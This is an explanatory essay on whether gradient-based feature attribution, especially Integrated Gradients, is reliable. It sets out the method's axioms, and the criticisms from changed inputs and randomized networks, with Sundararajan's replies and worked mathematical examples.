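# Is gradient-based attribution reliable? The critics and Mukund Sundararajan's replies

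## Integrated Gradients and the argument for axioms

Feature attribution is a set of techniques for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. A neural network that classifies photographs uses layers of arithmetic to turn many thousands of pixel values into a score for each label. Nobody can tell from the network's weights why a particular photograph scored high for "fireboat". An attribution method gives each pixel a number, its attribution, for how much it contributed to that score, positive if the pixel raised the score and negative if it lowered it. Researchers often lay these numbers over the photograph as an image called a saliency map. Many of the methods use gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes when an input value changes slightly. Since 2017, researchers have disputed how far these methods can be trusted, and much of the dispute concerns one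 method, Integrated Gradients (IG).

Mukund Sundararajan, one of IG's three inventors, is a computer scientist who by 2021 was a principal research scientist and director at Google. He wants attribution to identify which parts of an input are responsible for a network's prediction, and by how much. In *Using Attribution to Understand Deep Neural Networks*, Sundararajan (2021) describes a network that predicted cancer from X-rays with good accuracy. Attribution showed that it relied on barely visible pen marks that doctors had made on the images, and the model never went into use. The example shows how useful attribution can be, but if the pen marks had been highlighted because of a quirk in the attribution method, the developers would have thrown away a sound model.

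### Why the plain gradient can mislead

In a linear model attribution is easy: multiply each feature's coefficient by the feature's value. A deep network has no single coefficient per feature, but it does have a gradient, so an obvious first attempt is to multiply the gradient at the input by the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable network on which this fails:

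$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its argument when that is positive and 0 otherwise. So $f$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat after that. If the starting point is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and the only feature must account for the whole increase. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so the gradient method assigns it no credit.

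Researchers call this flattening saturation, and it happens in full-sized networks too. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017), a post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, describes how the same team tried the gradient on a photograph that an image classifier had correctly labelled "fireboat" with a score of 0.999961. The gradients times the pixel values added up to about 0.000046, leaving almost the whole score unexplained, and the map highlighted pixels below a bridge that were unrelated to the boat. When the team dimmed the photograph step by step towards black, the score hardly changed until only about a fifth of the brightness was left. In an earlier paper, *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had found saturation widespread across inputs in various networks.

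### The formula

The remedy is to collect gradients all the way from a reference input up to the actual one. The reference input is the baseline, and IG gives feature $i$ the attribution

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output for one label, $x$ is the input and $x'$ is the baseline. As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from baseline to input. With a black baseline, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the photograph at half brightness. The fraction in the integral is the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$ at that point, and the integral averages this slope over the line. The factor in front is the difference between the feature's input and baseline values. Multiplying the average slope by this difference gives a change in output, so one can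 read each attribution as that feature's share of the total change.

In the toy network, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2. IG multiplies this average by the distance, 2, to give 1, the right answer.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over equal steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. They advise checking that the attributions add up to the change in output, and taking more steps if they do not. On the toy network, five steps would compute the slope at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, where it is 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The resulting attribution is 0.8, but the output changed by 1, so five steps are too few.

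### The baseline and its blind spot

Integrated gradients uses a baseline because blame is comparative. When we say that a cause produced an effect, we compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause, and the baseline represents the input without the cause. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for object recognition and an all-zero embedding for text, where an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside a network. They want the network's score at the baseline to be near zero, so that the attributions divide up the whole score, and they also want the baseline to carry no signal. A near-zero score alone is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, and attributions measured from that picture would partly reflect the alteration. The choice of baseline is partly a matter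 of taste, since they concede that an image of random noise would work as well as a black one, though they say black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

It also has a consequence that much of the later argument depends on. If a feature has the same value in the input and in the baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, and so is the attribution, whatever the network does with that feature. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, give the example of a photograph of a blackbird. With a black baseline, the bird's black pixels get zero attribution even if the network recognizes the bird by them. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives a medical example, a hypothetical patient whose blood sugar reads 0, which would be fatal. With an all-zero baseline, IG gives blood sugar no importance, even though the model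 has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous.

Giving black pixels zero attribution is defensible if black means "nothing there", because a black pixel is then a missing feature and should get no credit. But this defence works only if the network also treats black as nothing, and the formula contains no check for that. Choosing another baseline colour doesn't solve the problem, because pixels of that colour then get zero attribution instead.

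### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justify IG by axioms, properties that they think any attribution method ought to have.

Sensitivity has two parts. First, if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient breaks this rule on the toy network. Second, a feature that the output does not depend on must get zero attribution. Later papers call this second rule "dummy".

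Implementation invariance means that two networks which give the same output for every input must receive the same attributions, however differently their builders wired them. The 2017 paper has a pair of examples:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$$

The inner parts differ whenever $x_1$ is below 1, but the outer ReLU then turns both results into 0, so $f$ and $g$ are the same function. At the input (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the output is 1, and IG gives 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ for both networks. DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, two rival methods that pass the score backwards layer by layer, give different attributions for $f$ and $g$. Whether this is a defect depends on what one wants to explain. Somebody interested in a network's internal mechanism might want the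 attributions to differ. Sundararajan and colleagues want to explain the function, so they hold that two training runs that end in the same function should get the same explanation.

Linearity requires that if a network is a weighted sum of other networks, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. IG has this property because accumulating slope times distance along a path gives the total change, by the fundamental theorem of calculus for paths. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, supplied a proof that handles the kinks in real networks. Symmetry requires two features to receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

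### The uniqueness claim

Many methods might satisfy a list of axioms like this one, so "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) also argues, in two steps, that these axioms single out IG.

Integrated Gradients accumulates gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The paper calls any method that accumulates them along a path between these points, straight or not, a path method. Sundararajan and colleagues claim that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the dummy rule. They take this from a theorem in economics about how to split the cost of a shared project among its users. They also claim that the straight line is the only path that respects symmetry. For example, with $F = x_1 x_2$, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), a path that raises $x_1$ to 1 first and then raises $x_2$ gives all the credit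 to $x_2$, because the product stays at zero until $x_2$ moves. The straight line gives each feature half the credit.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that averaging over several paths can also satisfy the axioms. The Shapley-Shubik method does this by switching features from baseline to input value one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the results. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), IG attributes the whole change to $x_1$, because it is the smaller value and so determines the minimum. Shapley-Shubik attributes half to each feature. The paper calls a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective" and favors IG for practical reasons. With 10,000 pixels, there are far too many orders to compute them all, and the partly switched images may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

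Both steps needed correcting. The theorem from economics concerns costs, which never fall when somebody demands more, whereas a network's output can fall as a feature grows. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the claim about path methods is false without that restriction, because a path that doubles back on itself satisfies the same axioms but is outside the intended class. They restored the result by adding an axiom that no attribution may be negative if no move from the baseline towards the input lowers the output. The symmetry axiom covers only cases where two features share their start and end values. Lerma and Lucas built a path that is straight in those cases and bends otherwise, so it also satisfies the axiom. They admit that the construction is artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line.

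Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, restate the uniqueness claim as a set of theorems. Each theorem states that IG is the only method within a given class that satisfies a particular list of axioms. One list consists of completeness, linearity, the dummy rule and "symmetric monotonicity", roughly the rule that a feature with a steeper slope everywhere must get at least as much attribution per unit of change. Symmetric monotonicity also requires that a feature equal to its baseline value get zero attribution. Anyone who objects to the blackbird result can therefore reject that axiom, and the theorem gives them no reason to accept it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists.

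The style of argument has lasted regardless. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which proposes a new variant of the method, goes through the axioms one by one, proving those that hold and explaining why the remaining one does not.

### Why axioms and not experiments

Researchers had already been testing attributions. One test alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the score drops, on the theory that a good method finds the pixels that matter. In another, people draw a box around the object in each image, and the experimenter measures how much of the attribution falls inside.

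Sundararajan and colleagues object that a strange result in such a test could come from the altered data, the network or the attribution method. If the score drops sharply after the alteration, the pixels may have been important, or the network may be responding erratically to an image unlike any it saw in training. If much of the attribution falls outside the box, the method may be at fault, or the network may really use the surroundings, as it seems to with a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which the leaf is also highlighted. They report that "every empirical evaluation technique we could think of" failed to distinguish between artifacts of perturbing the data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. They conclude that axioms rule out artifacts of the method.

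Sundararajan and his coauthors' complaint about experiments is strong, at least against the two tests they describe, but their conclusion about axioms claims too much. A proof that IG satisfies completeness holds for every network and needs no test, but it rules out only the errors that completeness forbids. The zero on the blackbird breaks none of the 2017 axioms, yet a user would reasonably call it an artifact of the method. Sundararajan and his coauthors also do not fully follow their own rule, because they print IG maps next to gradient maps and say that IG better reflects the distinctive features of the image. This is an empirical judgment made by eye and is open to the same doubts.

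### Measuring how far two attributions agree

Critics ran experiments anyway, some by changing the inputs and some by randomizing the network, and for that they needed a number for how alike two sets of attributions are. A common choice is the Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores and ignores their size. Suppose a method scores four pixels twice, before and after some change:

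| Pixel | Score before | Rank | Score after | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| C | 0.3 | 3 | 0.2 | 3 |
| D | 0.1 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 |

With $n$ items and no ties, the correlation is $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (n(n^2 - 1))$, where $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. A and B have swapped places, so the squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. The correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for fully reversed orders, and near 0 on average for unrelated orders. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

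The result can depend heavily on whether one keeps the minus signs. Suppose the scores after the change were 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and −1.0. The order is still A, B, C, D, so the correlation is 1. But many saliency maps show absolute values, and if one drops the signs before ranking, D moves from last place to first and the correlation falls to −0.2.

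## Challenges from changed inputs

In 2017, two groups of researchers tested attribution methods by changing the input in ways that should make no difference. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, changed the numbers that encode an image and adjusted the network to cancel the change. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, changed the picture itself too slightly for a person to notice, without changing the network. Both times, the predicted label stayed the same but the attributions from Integrated Gradients (IG) changed. This result depends on the analyst's choice of baseline in the first study and mostly on the network in the second.

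### A shift that the network cancels

Brightness has no natural zero in a computer, so one developer may store black as 0 and white as 1, while another may store black as −1 and white as 0. Kindermans and colleagues asked whether this choice affects attributions.

A neuron in a network's first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant called the bias. In symbols, it computes $w\cdot x + b$. Suppose a developer adds the same vector $m$ to every image and replaces the bias with $b - w\cdot m$. Then

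$$w\cdot(x+m) + (b - w\cdot m) = w\cdot x + b$$

The neuron's value is unchanged, so nothing later in the network changes. Without any retraining, the new network gives each shifted image the same output that the old network gave the original, and the gradients match too. Kindermans and his coauthors argue that the attributions should also match, a requirement they call input invariance.

They tried it on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, white on black. Their first network had three layers of 1,024 neurons and took pixels between 0 and 1. They used a shift of −1, so the second network took pixels between −1 and 0. Both networks were 98.3% accurate.

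The plain gradient passed the test, as did Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet, two methods for finding the input patterns that activate a network's neurons. None of the three multiplies anything by the pixel values. Multiplying the gradient by the input failed because it uses those values, which had changed.

For IG, the result depended on the baseline. IG failed with a "zero" baseline, which is 0 at every pixel in both encodings, but passed with a "black" baseline, which uses the smallest pixel value in the dataset and so is 0 in one encoding and −1 in the other.

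Then they designed shifts that would make IG fail with the black baseline. They added a checkerboard pattern to every image and adjusted the biases to cancel it. A baseline with one value everywhere cannot match a shift that varies from pixel to pixel, so the checkerboard appeared in the IG map. They also drew a cat by hand and worked backwards to a shift that would make gradient times input show the cat. They limited this shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. IG's maps for the digit also showed the cat, with either baseline.

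| Method | Shift of −1 | Checkerboard or cat |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | fails | fails |
| IG, zero baseline | fails | fails |
| IG, black baseline | passes | fails |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, zero reference | fails | fails |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternAttribution reference | passes | passes |

Deep Taylor Decomposition passes the score backwards layer by layer and, like IG, needs a reference point. PatternAttribution, from earlier work by Kindermans, computes that point from how the data vary with each neuron's output. Adding a constant to the data doesn't affect this. SmoothGrad averages a method's results over noisy copies of the image, but methods that failed without it also failed with it.

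### The same test with two pixels

The network $f_1(a, b) = 2a + b$ takes two pixels and outputs 2 for the input (1, 0). Shifting both pixels by −1 turns the input into (0, −1), and the network adjusted for this shift, $f_2(a, b) = 2a + b + 3$, also outputs 2. Both networks have a slope of 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$ everywhere, so IG multiplies each slope by that pixel's distance from the baseline.

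With a zero baseline, IG gives (2, 0) for the first network and (0, −1) for the second. If the baseline moves with the data, to (−1, −1), IG gives (2, 0) for both networks.

The point (0, 0) is a black image in the first code and a white one in the second. IG on $f_1$ also gives (0, −1) when the baseline is the first code's white image, (1, 1). So the first map compares the input with black, which scores 0, and the second compares it with white, which scores 3. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to 2 in the first case and −1 in the second, so any method that satisfies completeness and keeps its baseline at numerical zero must fail this test.

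The checkerboard works the same way. If we add 0.5 to the first pixel only, the input becomes (1.5, 0) and the network becomes $2a + b - 1$, which still outputs 2. The smallest pixel value in the data is still 0, so the "black" baseline is (0, 0), and IG gives (3, 0). But the image that used to be black is now (0.5, 0), and with that baseline IG gives (2, 0) again.

For every network and every constant shift $m$, including the cat image, IG attributions stay the same if the baseline moves with the input. The difference between the input and the baseline doesn't change, and the adjusted network has the same gradients along the new line between them as the original network had along the old one, so both factors in the IG formula are unchanged.

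### The formula and the choice of baseline

None of this violates implementation invariance, because $f_1$ and $f_2$ are different functions. At (0, 0), $f_1$ outputs 0 and $f_2$ outputs 3. Kindermans and his coauthors propose input invariance as an additional axiom and do not claim a violation of implementation invariance.

One can defend IG by saying that the formula is fine as long as the baseline keeps its meaning. This defence follows from the algebra, but it doesn't come from IG's inventors. Kindermans and his coauthors thank Sundararajan and Taly for feedback, but neither Sundararajan nor Taly seems to have published a reply. Their 2018 paper, *A Note About*, responds only to a different challenge, based on randomized networks.

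Sundararajan had endorsed the principle behind the defence years before, though. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) list affine scale invariance, the axiom that a variable's units and zero point should not affect its attribution. For example, temperature should get the same attribution in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. They note that the Aumann-Shapley method, the economics technique on which IG is based, satisfies the axiom.

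*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) includes affine scale invariance in a set of axioms that only IG satisfies, given some technical conditions. The proof shifts the features one at a time until the baseline is zero. Because each feature can have a different shift, the axiom also covers the checkerboard.

Unlike input invariance, affine scale invariance requires the baseline to be converted along with the input. For example, someone who switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit must change a baseline of 0 to 32. Leaving it at 0 would mean comparing with a much colder day, so the different answer would come from the changed baseline, not from a flaw in the formula.

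Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, reran the MNIST test with a uniform shift of 0.5 and moved the zero baseline by the same amount, which restored the original map. Tan also tried a cross-shaped shift and reports that moving the baseline did not restore the map. This conflicts with the algebra, which applies to any shift that the biases really cancel. Tan's explanation relies on curves computed for images with the same value at every pixel. A cross-shaped baseline is not such an image, so I would trust the algebra.

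The defence still leaves a gap, because the axioms don't determine which baseline to use. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image, which they describe as having all pixel intensities at zero. If pixels range from −1 to 0, a black image is not all zeros, so an analyst cannot follow both parts of that advice. An analyst who has no record of a network's preprocessing may not even know what 0 represents. Sundararajan and colleagues also advise checking that the baseline scores near zero. This check would catch the mistake in the two-pixel example, where white scores 3, but a wrong baseline can also happen to score near zero.

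The shift of −1 is more worrying in practice because developers routinely make such choices. Producing the checkerboard or the cat requires tampering with both the data and the network. It also requires a separate bias for each first-layer neuron, whereas the convolutional networks common in image recognition share one bias across many positions. A person would notice a cat in the map of a digit, as Kindermans and his coauthors point out, but might not notice the equivalent in audio or text. They suggest normalizing the data to undo such shifts, but doubt that this would handle every possible transformation.

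Input invariance is a fair test of IG combined with a rule for choosing the baseline, and "always use zero" is a bad rule. In *Attribution in Scale and Space*, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) concede that the choice of baseline matters significantly, and for images and sound they replace the baseline with a series of blurred copies of the input. Their variant should pass the test when the shift is uniform, because blurring does not alter a uniform change in brightness. It should fail when the shift is a checkerboard, because blurring alters the pattern.

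### Small changes to the picture

Ghorbani and colleagues searched for pairs of images that look the same to a person and get the same label from the network, but have very different attribution maps. They worry about a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. If an almost identical scan, also labelled malignant, had a map that highlighted a different area, the doctor would have little reason to rely on either map.

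They tested the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and IG on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, had labelled correctly. For IG, they used 100 steps and an average image as the baseline. They took the absolute value of each score and divided it by the total for its map, so only relative importance counted.

Even random noise had a large effect. Moving each pixel up or down at random by 8, about 3% of the usual brightness range of 0 to 255, changed the maps so much that the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average, for all three methods. Changes designed to disturb the map altered it far more. In one case the network still labelled a photograph "trailer truck", but the maps highlighted a cloud above the truck.

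The 30% figure sounds worse than it is. Networks of this kind typically take images of about 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated lists of 1,000 would share only about 2%. The measure also counts a top score that moves to the neighbouring pixel as a complete miss. Ghorbani and his coauthors report in an appendix that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. The designed changes are stronger evidence because they did change that shape substantially.

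IG was the hardest of the three methods to disturb. Averaging gradients over a whole line probably helps, since a change must affect many points on the line to alter the result much. But *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) finds that methods that average gradients over noisy copies of the image are steadier than IG on most measures, especially on ImageNet.

### The curvature argument

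Ghorbani and his coauthors explain the fragility by curvature, meaning that a network's slopes change from place to place. In a linear model the slopes are constant, so no change to the input can affect the gradient. Their simplest curved model is $S = g(w\cdot x)$, a weighted sum followed by a function $g$ that bends. Its slope for feature $i$ is $w_i\, g'(w\cdot x)$. If the input moves by a small amount $\delta$, that slope changes by about $w_i\, g''(w\cdot x)\,(w\cdot\delta)$. Dividing the change by the original slope gives the relative change:

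$$\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}\,(w\cdot\delta)$$

The last factor, $w\cdot\delta$, can be large even when no single pixel changes much. If every pixel changes by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the weighted sum, $w\cdot\delta$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For $d$ equal weights whose squares add up to 1, this is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, so 100 pixels give $10\epsilon$ and 10,000 pixels give $100\epsilon$. This fits their finding that maps were harder to disturb for CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, than for ImageNet.

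However, the formula does not depend on $i$, so every feature's slope grows or shrinks by the same factor. The pixels therefore stay in the same order, the top 1,000 stay the same, and the Spearman correlation between the two gradient maps is 1. Dividing each map by its total cancels the factor. The model shows how small changes add up across many pixels, but it cannot produce the reordering that the experiments measured.

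For that, the slopes of different features have to change by different factors. A kink is enough:

$$S(a, b) = \max(2a + b,\; a + 2b)$$

The function max(2x + y, x + 2y) shows how a small change in the input can reverse an attribution. At (1.01, 1) the first expression is larger, so the gradient is (2, 1). At (1, 1.01) the second is larger, so the gradient is (1, 2). Integrated gradients (IG) with a zero baseline gives (2.02, 1) and then (1, 2.02), because the same expression stays larger along the whole line from the baseline to each point. Changing each feature by 0.01 therefore reverses their ranking under both methods, while the output stays at 3.02. Ghorbani and his coauthors similarly describe networks as nearly flat pieces that meet at many edges, with the most fragile inputs close to an edge.

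### A fragile network or a faulty method

Both maps in the last example are correct. The function responds more to $a$ at the first point and more to $b$ at the second, and a method that gave the same ranking at both would hide this. Ghorbani and his coauthors concede that in their own results the gradient "correctly captures the infinitesimal sensitivity at the two inputs", and they attribute the difference between the maps to the network's fragility. Their experiment shows that a map for one image may be a poor guide to the next, even when the two look identical, but it doesn't show that IG is wrong about either image.

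Changing how a network is trained can make its attributions more stable, as we would expect if the network is partly responsible for the instability. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) describes a way to train networks for this. Under the kind of designed input changes that Ghorbani's team had introduced, these networks' attributions were consistently more stable than those of ordinarily trained networks, though the networks were slightly less accurate.

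Changing the method can also make the maps steadier, but not necessarily more accurate. In the kinked example, averaging the gradient over noisy copies of either point would give roughly (1.5, 1.5). That average describes the neighbourhood well but doesn't exactly describe either point. Whether it is an improvement depends on whether the user wants to know about this one image or about images like it.

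In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) want a test that measures the attribution method's weaknesses separately from the network's. They object that images that look alike to people may differ to the network. In one example, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies when random noise was limited to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% when the limit was 0.06. They therefore count two inputs as similar only if the network also gives them nearly the same score for the predicted label, and they measure how far the attributions differ between such inputs.

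This removes cases where the attributions changed because the score did. It does not fully separate the method's effects from the network's, because a network can compute the same score in different ways. The two points in the kinked example are close together and have identical scores, so they would count as similar, and IG would be penalized for correctly showing that the more important feature had changed.

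## Challenges from randomized networks, and the 2018 reply

Replacing all of a network's learned weights with random numbers erases everything it learned in training, so an attribution map that explains its predictions should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* and reported that the maps stayed much the same. Sundararajan and Taly replied to this workshop paper within months, and a larger study by Adebayo's team followed at the end of the year.

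The result matters to anyone who uses attributions to check a model. Developers who see pen marks highlighted on an X-ray conclude that their network relies on pen marks. That conclusion doesn't follow if an untrained network would produce the same highlights.

### Randomizing a network from the top down

Adebayo and his coauthors ran this parameter randomization test on Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and on two small networks trained on MNIST digits. They randomized the weights of one layer or block after another, from the output towards the input, and recomputed the maps each time. They compared each new map with the original using Spearman rank correlation, averaged over 200 images per dataset. They chose a rank measure because they see ranking the parts of an input as the main use of an explanation.

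Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM gave the same maps however much of the network was random. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU. Guided GradCAM multiplies the resulting map by GradCAM, a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layer. For Integrated Gradients (IG) and the plain gradient, the correlation fell at first and then held fairly steady while the middle of Inception became random. The plain gradient changed the most once the randomization reached the lower layers. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that random and trained networks give explanations that are "both visually and quantitatively similar".

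They suspected that the maps mostly reflect low-level features such as edges, which a convolutional network's architecture lets it detect even when its weights are random. They cited an earlier experiment in which a classifier using features from an untrained MNIST network misclassified only 2% of the test digits.

### Shared zeros

Sundararajan and Taly replied in June 2018 with a short note that covers only IG on MNIST. They argued that two choices in the analysis produced the high correlations. Adebayo's team had dropped the minus signs before ranking the scores and included pixels to which IG gives zero in every network.

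The zeros come from the baseline, because IG gives zero to any pixel that has its baseline value. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, so with a black baseline, about 627 of the 784 pixels get exactly zero from both the trained and the random network. Taking absolute values makes zero the lowest possible score, so these pixels tie for last place in both rankings. The ties raise the correlation between the rankings, even if the other 157 pixels are ranked in unrelated orders.

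Sundararajan and Taly simulated the effect with pairs of random positive lists. When half the entries were zero in both lists, the correlation was already above 0.8. One can also calculate the effect for large images. Suppose a share $p$ of the entries is zero in both lists, and the remaining entries are positive and unrelated. If ranks run from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, the tied zeros all get rank $p/2$, the middle of their range. The other entries spread evenly between $p$ and 1, so their average rank is $(1+p)/2$. The average over the whole list is $1/2$, so the zeros are $(1-p)/2$ below it and the other entries are on average $p/2$ above it.

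The correlation is the covariance of the two lists of ranks divided by their variance. Since the nonzero entries are unrelated, only the gap between the two groups contributes to the covariance:

$$p\left(\frac{1-p}{2}\right)^2 + (1-p)\left(\frac{p}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{p(1-p)}{4}$$

The variance also includes the spread of the nonzero ranks, which adds $(1-p)^3/12$. Dividing and simplifying gives

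$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is 0.86, which matches the simulation in the note. At $p = 0.8$ it is 0.98, so the attributions from two unrelated networks would appear to agree almost perfectly on an MNIST digit.

Shared zeros explain the MNIST result well but cannot explain much on ImageNet, where few photographs have large areas of pure black. By the same formula, they would produce a correlation of only 0.14 in a photograph where 5% of the pixels exactly match the baseline. Sundararajan and Taly thought their points probably applied to other tasks, but they did not test any.

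### The corrected correlations

Sundararajan and Taly then repeated the test on 50 MNIST images and corrected for both choices.

| Comparison of trained and randomized networks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| All pixels, signs dropped | nearly 1.0 |
| Only pixels that are not black, signs dropped | about 0.4 |
| All pixels, signs kept | 0.0 |

Pixel brightness can explain why the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random and then stayed there. With a black baseline, IG multiplies each pixel's average slope by its brightness, and randomizing the network changes the slopes but not the brightness. If two pixels have brightness 1 and 0.2, and each gets a random slope between 0 and 1, the brighter pixel gets the larger attribution nine times out of ten. Two random networks will therefore usually rank the pair the same way. To check this explanation, Sundararajan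 and Taly multiplied digit images by pairs of random vectors and measured the correlation between the two products. It averaged 0.424, close to the correlation for the randomized networks.

Keeping the signs removes the resemblance because a random slope is as likely to be negative as positive. Bright pixels then rank at the top or the bottom by chance, while black pixels rank in the middle and add nothing to the correlation. But a score of 0.0 is weaker evidence for IG than it seems, because a useless method that gave each pixel its own brightness with a random sign would also score about 0.0 with signs kept, though it would score 1.0 with signs dropped.

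Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, credit the note with showing that IG passes the test when the signs are kept. That is right about the signed correlation, but the note claims less. Sundararajan and Taly write in its introduction that "we do not show that local explanation methods are trustworthy". They claimed only that the workshop paper had not shown these methods to be untrustworthy.

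### Signs in the pictures

Adebayo's team had also compared the maps by eye, and Sundararajan and Taly blamed that result too on taking absolute values of the attributions. Dropping the sign makes a pixel that counts against a label look the same as one that counts for it. When they drew positive and negative attributions separately, parts of a figure 8 flipped from positive to negative as the network became random. The trained network's map highlighted whole strokes, while the random networks' maps looked disjointed.

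The critics had followed a common practice in taking absolute values, though, and IG's inventors had done the same. For the fireboat pictures in their 2017 post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, they added up the absolute values of the red, green and blue attributions at each pixel. Researchers still have reasons to use both signed and unsigned attributions. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares the two for a new IG variant. The unsigned version did better in every test of whether the highlighted pixels affected the network's output, and the signed version did better on two of three measures of how well the map located the object.

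Even a signed picture usually hides how large the attributions are, because software rescales each map so that its lowest value is black and its highest is white. Sundararajan and Taly found that the sum of IG's attributions, which completeness ties to the network's score, approached zero as the network became random, so the raw attributions did reflect the change. Part of this fall may come from the small size of the new weights, whose standard deviation was only 0.01 in this procedure. A network with such small weights gives every input a small score.

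### *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, was the larger study, presented at NeurIPS in December 2018. According to a notice on the revised workshop paper, the new study would address the concerns in the note. The study does not cite the note, but it reports rank correlations with and without signs and shows maps drawn both ways. It does not adopt the other correction, which was to leave out the pixels that match the baseline.

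It also adds two measures of how similar two maps look. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and the other measure compares the directions of edges.

| Method | Verdict or result |
|---|---|
| Gradient, GradCAM | pass |
| Guided Backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | fail |
| IG, gradient times input | signed rank correlation falls to zero, but the picture still shows the object |

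The similarity measures gave conflicting results for IG, most clearly on a photograph of a junco, a small bird. The signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers of Inception were randomized. After several more blocks were randomized, a viewer could still make out the bird, and the unsigned correlation, SSIM and the edge measure all showed that the map still resembled the original. Adebayo and his coauthors computed SSIM and the edge measure on signed maps of ImageNet photographs, so neither dropped signs nor MNIST's black background can explain those two results. But blank areas can also raise SSIM, because it is high for two windows that are both nearly flat and close to zero.

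They also argued that completeness, a property of the total, would not change how people perceive a picture. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeated the top-down test and again found that some methods keep the structure of their maps when the whole network is random.

In a report published by NIPS, one reviewer of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) thought the draft described Guided Backpropagation incorrectly and asked whether the implementation was right. The reviewer separately objected that the Guided GradCAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backpropagation maps. On the page that hosts their code, Adebayo and colleagues later withdrew the statement that Guided Backpropagation maps never change under randomization. Randomizing the lower layers does distort them. They still found that the map from a fully random network strongly resembles the input, and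 they stand by their overall findings.

### Shuffled labels

In the study's other test, the data randomization test, Adebayo and his coauthors shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7. They trained a network until it got more than 95% of these labels right. The network could do this only by memorizing the images, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

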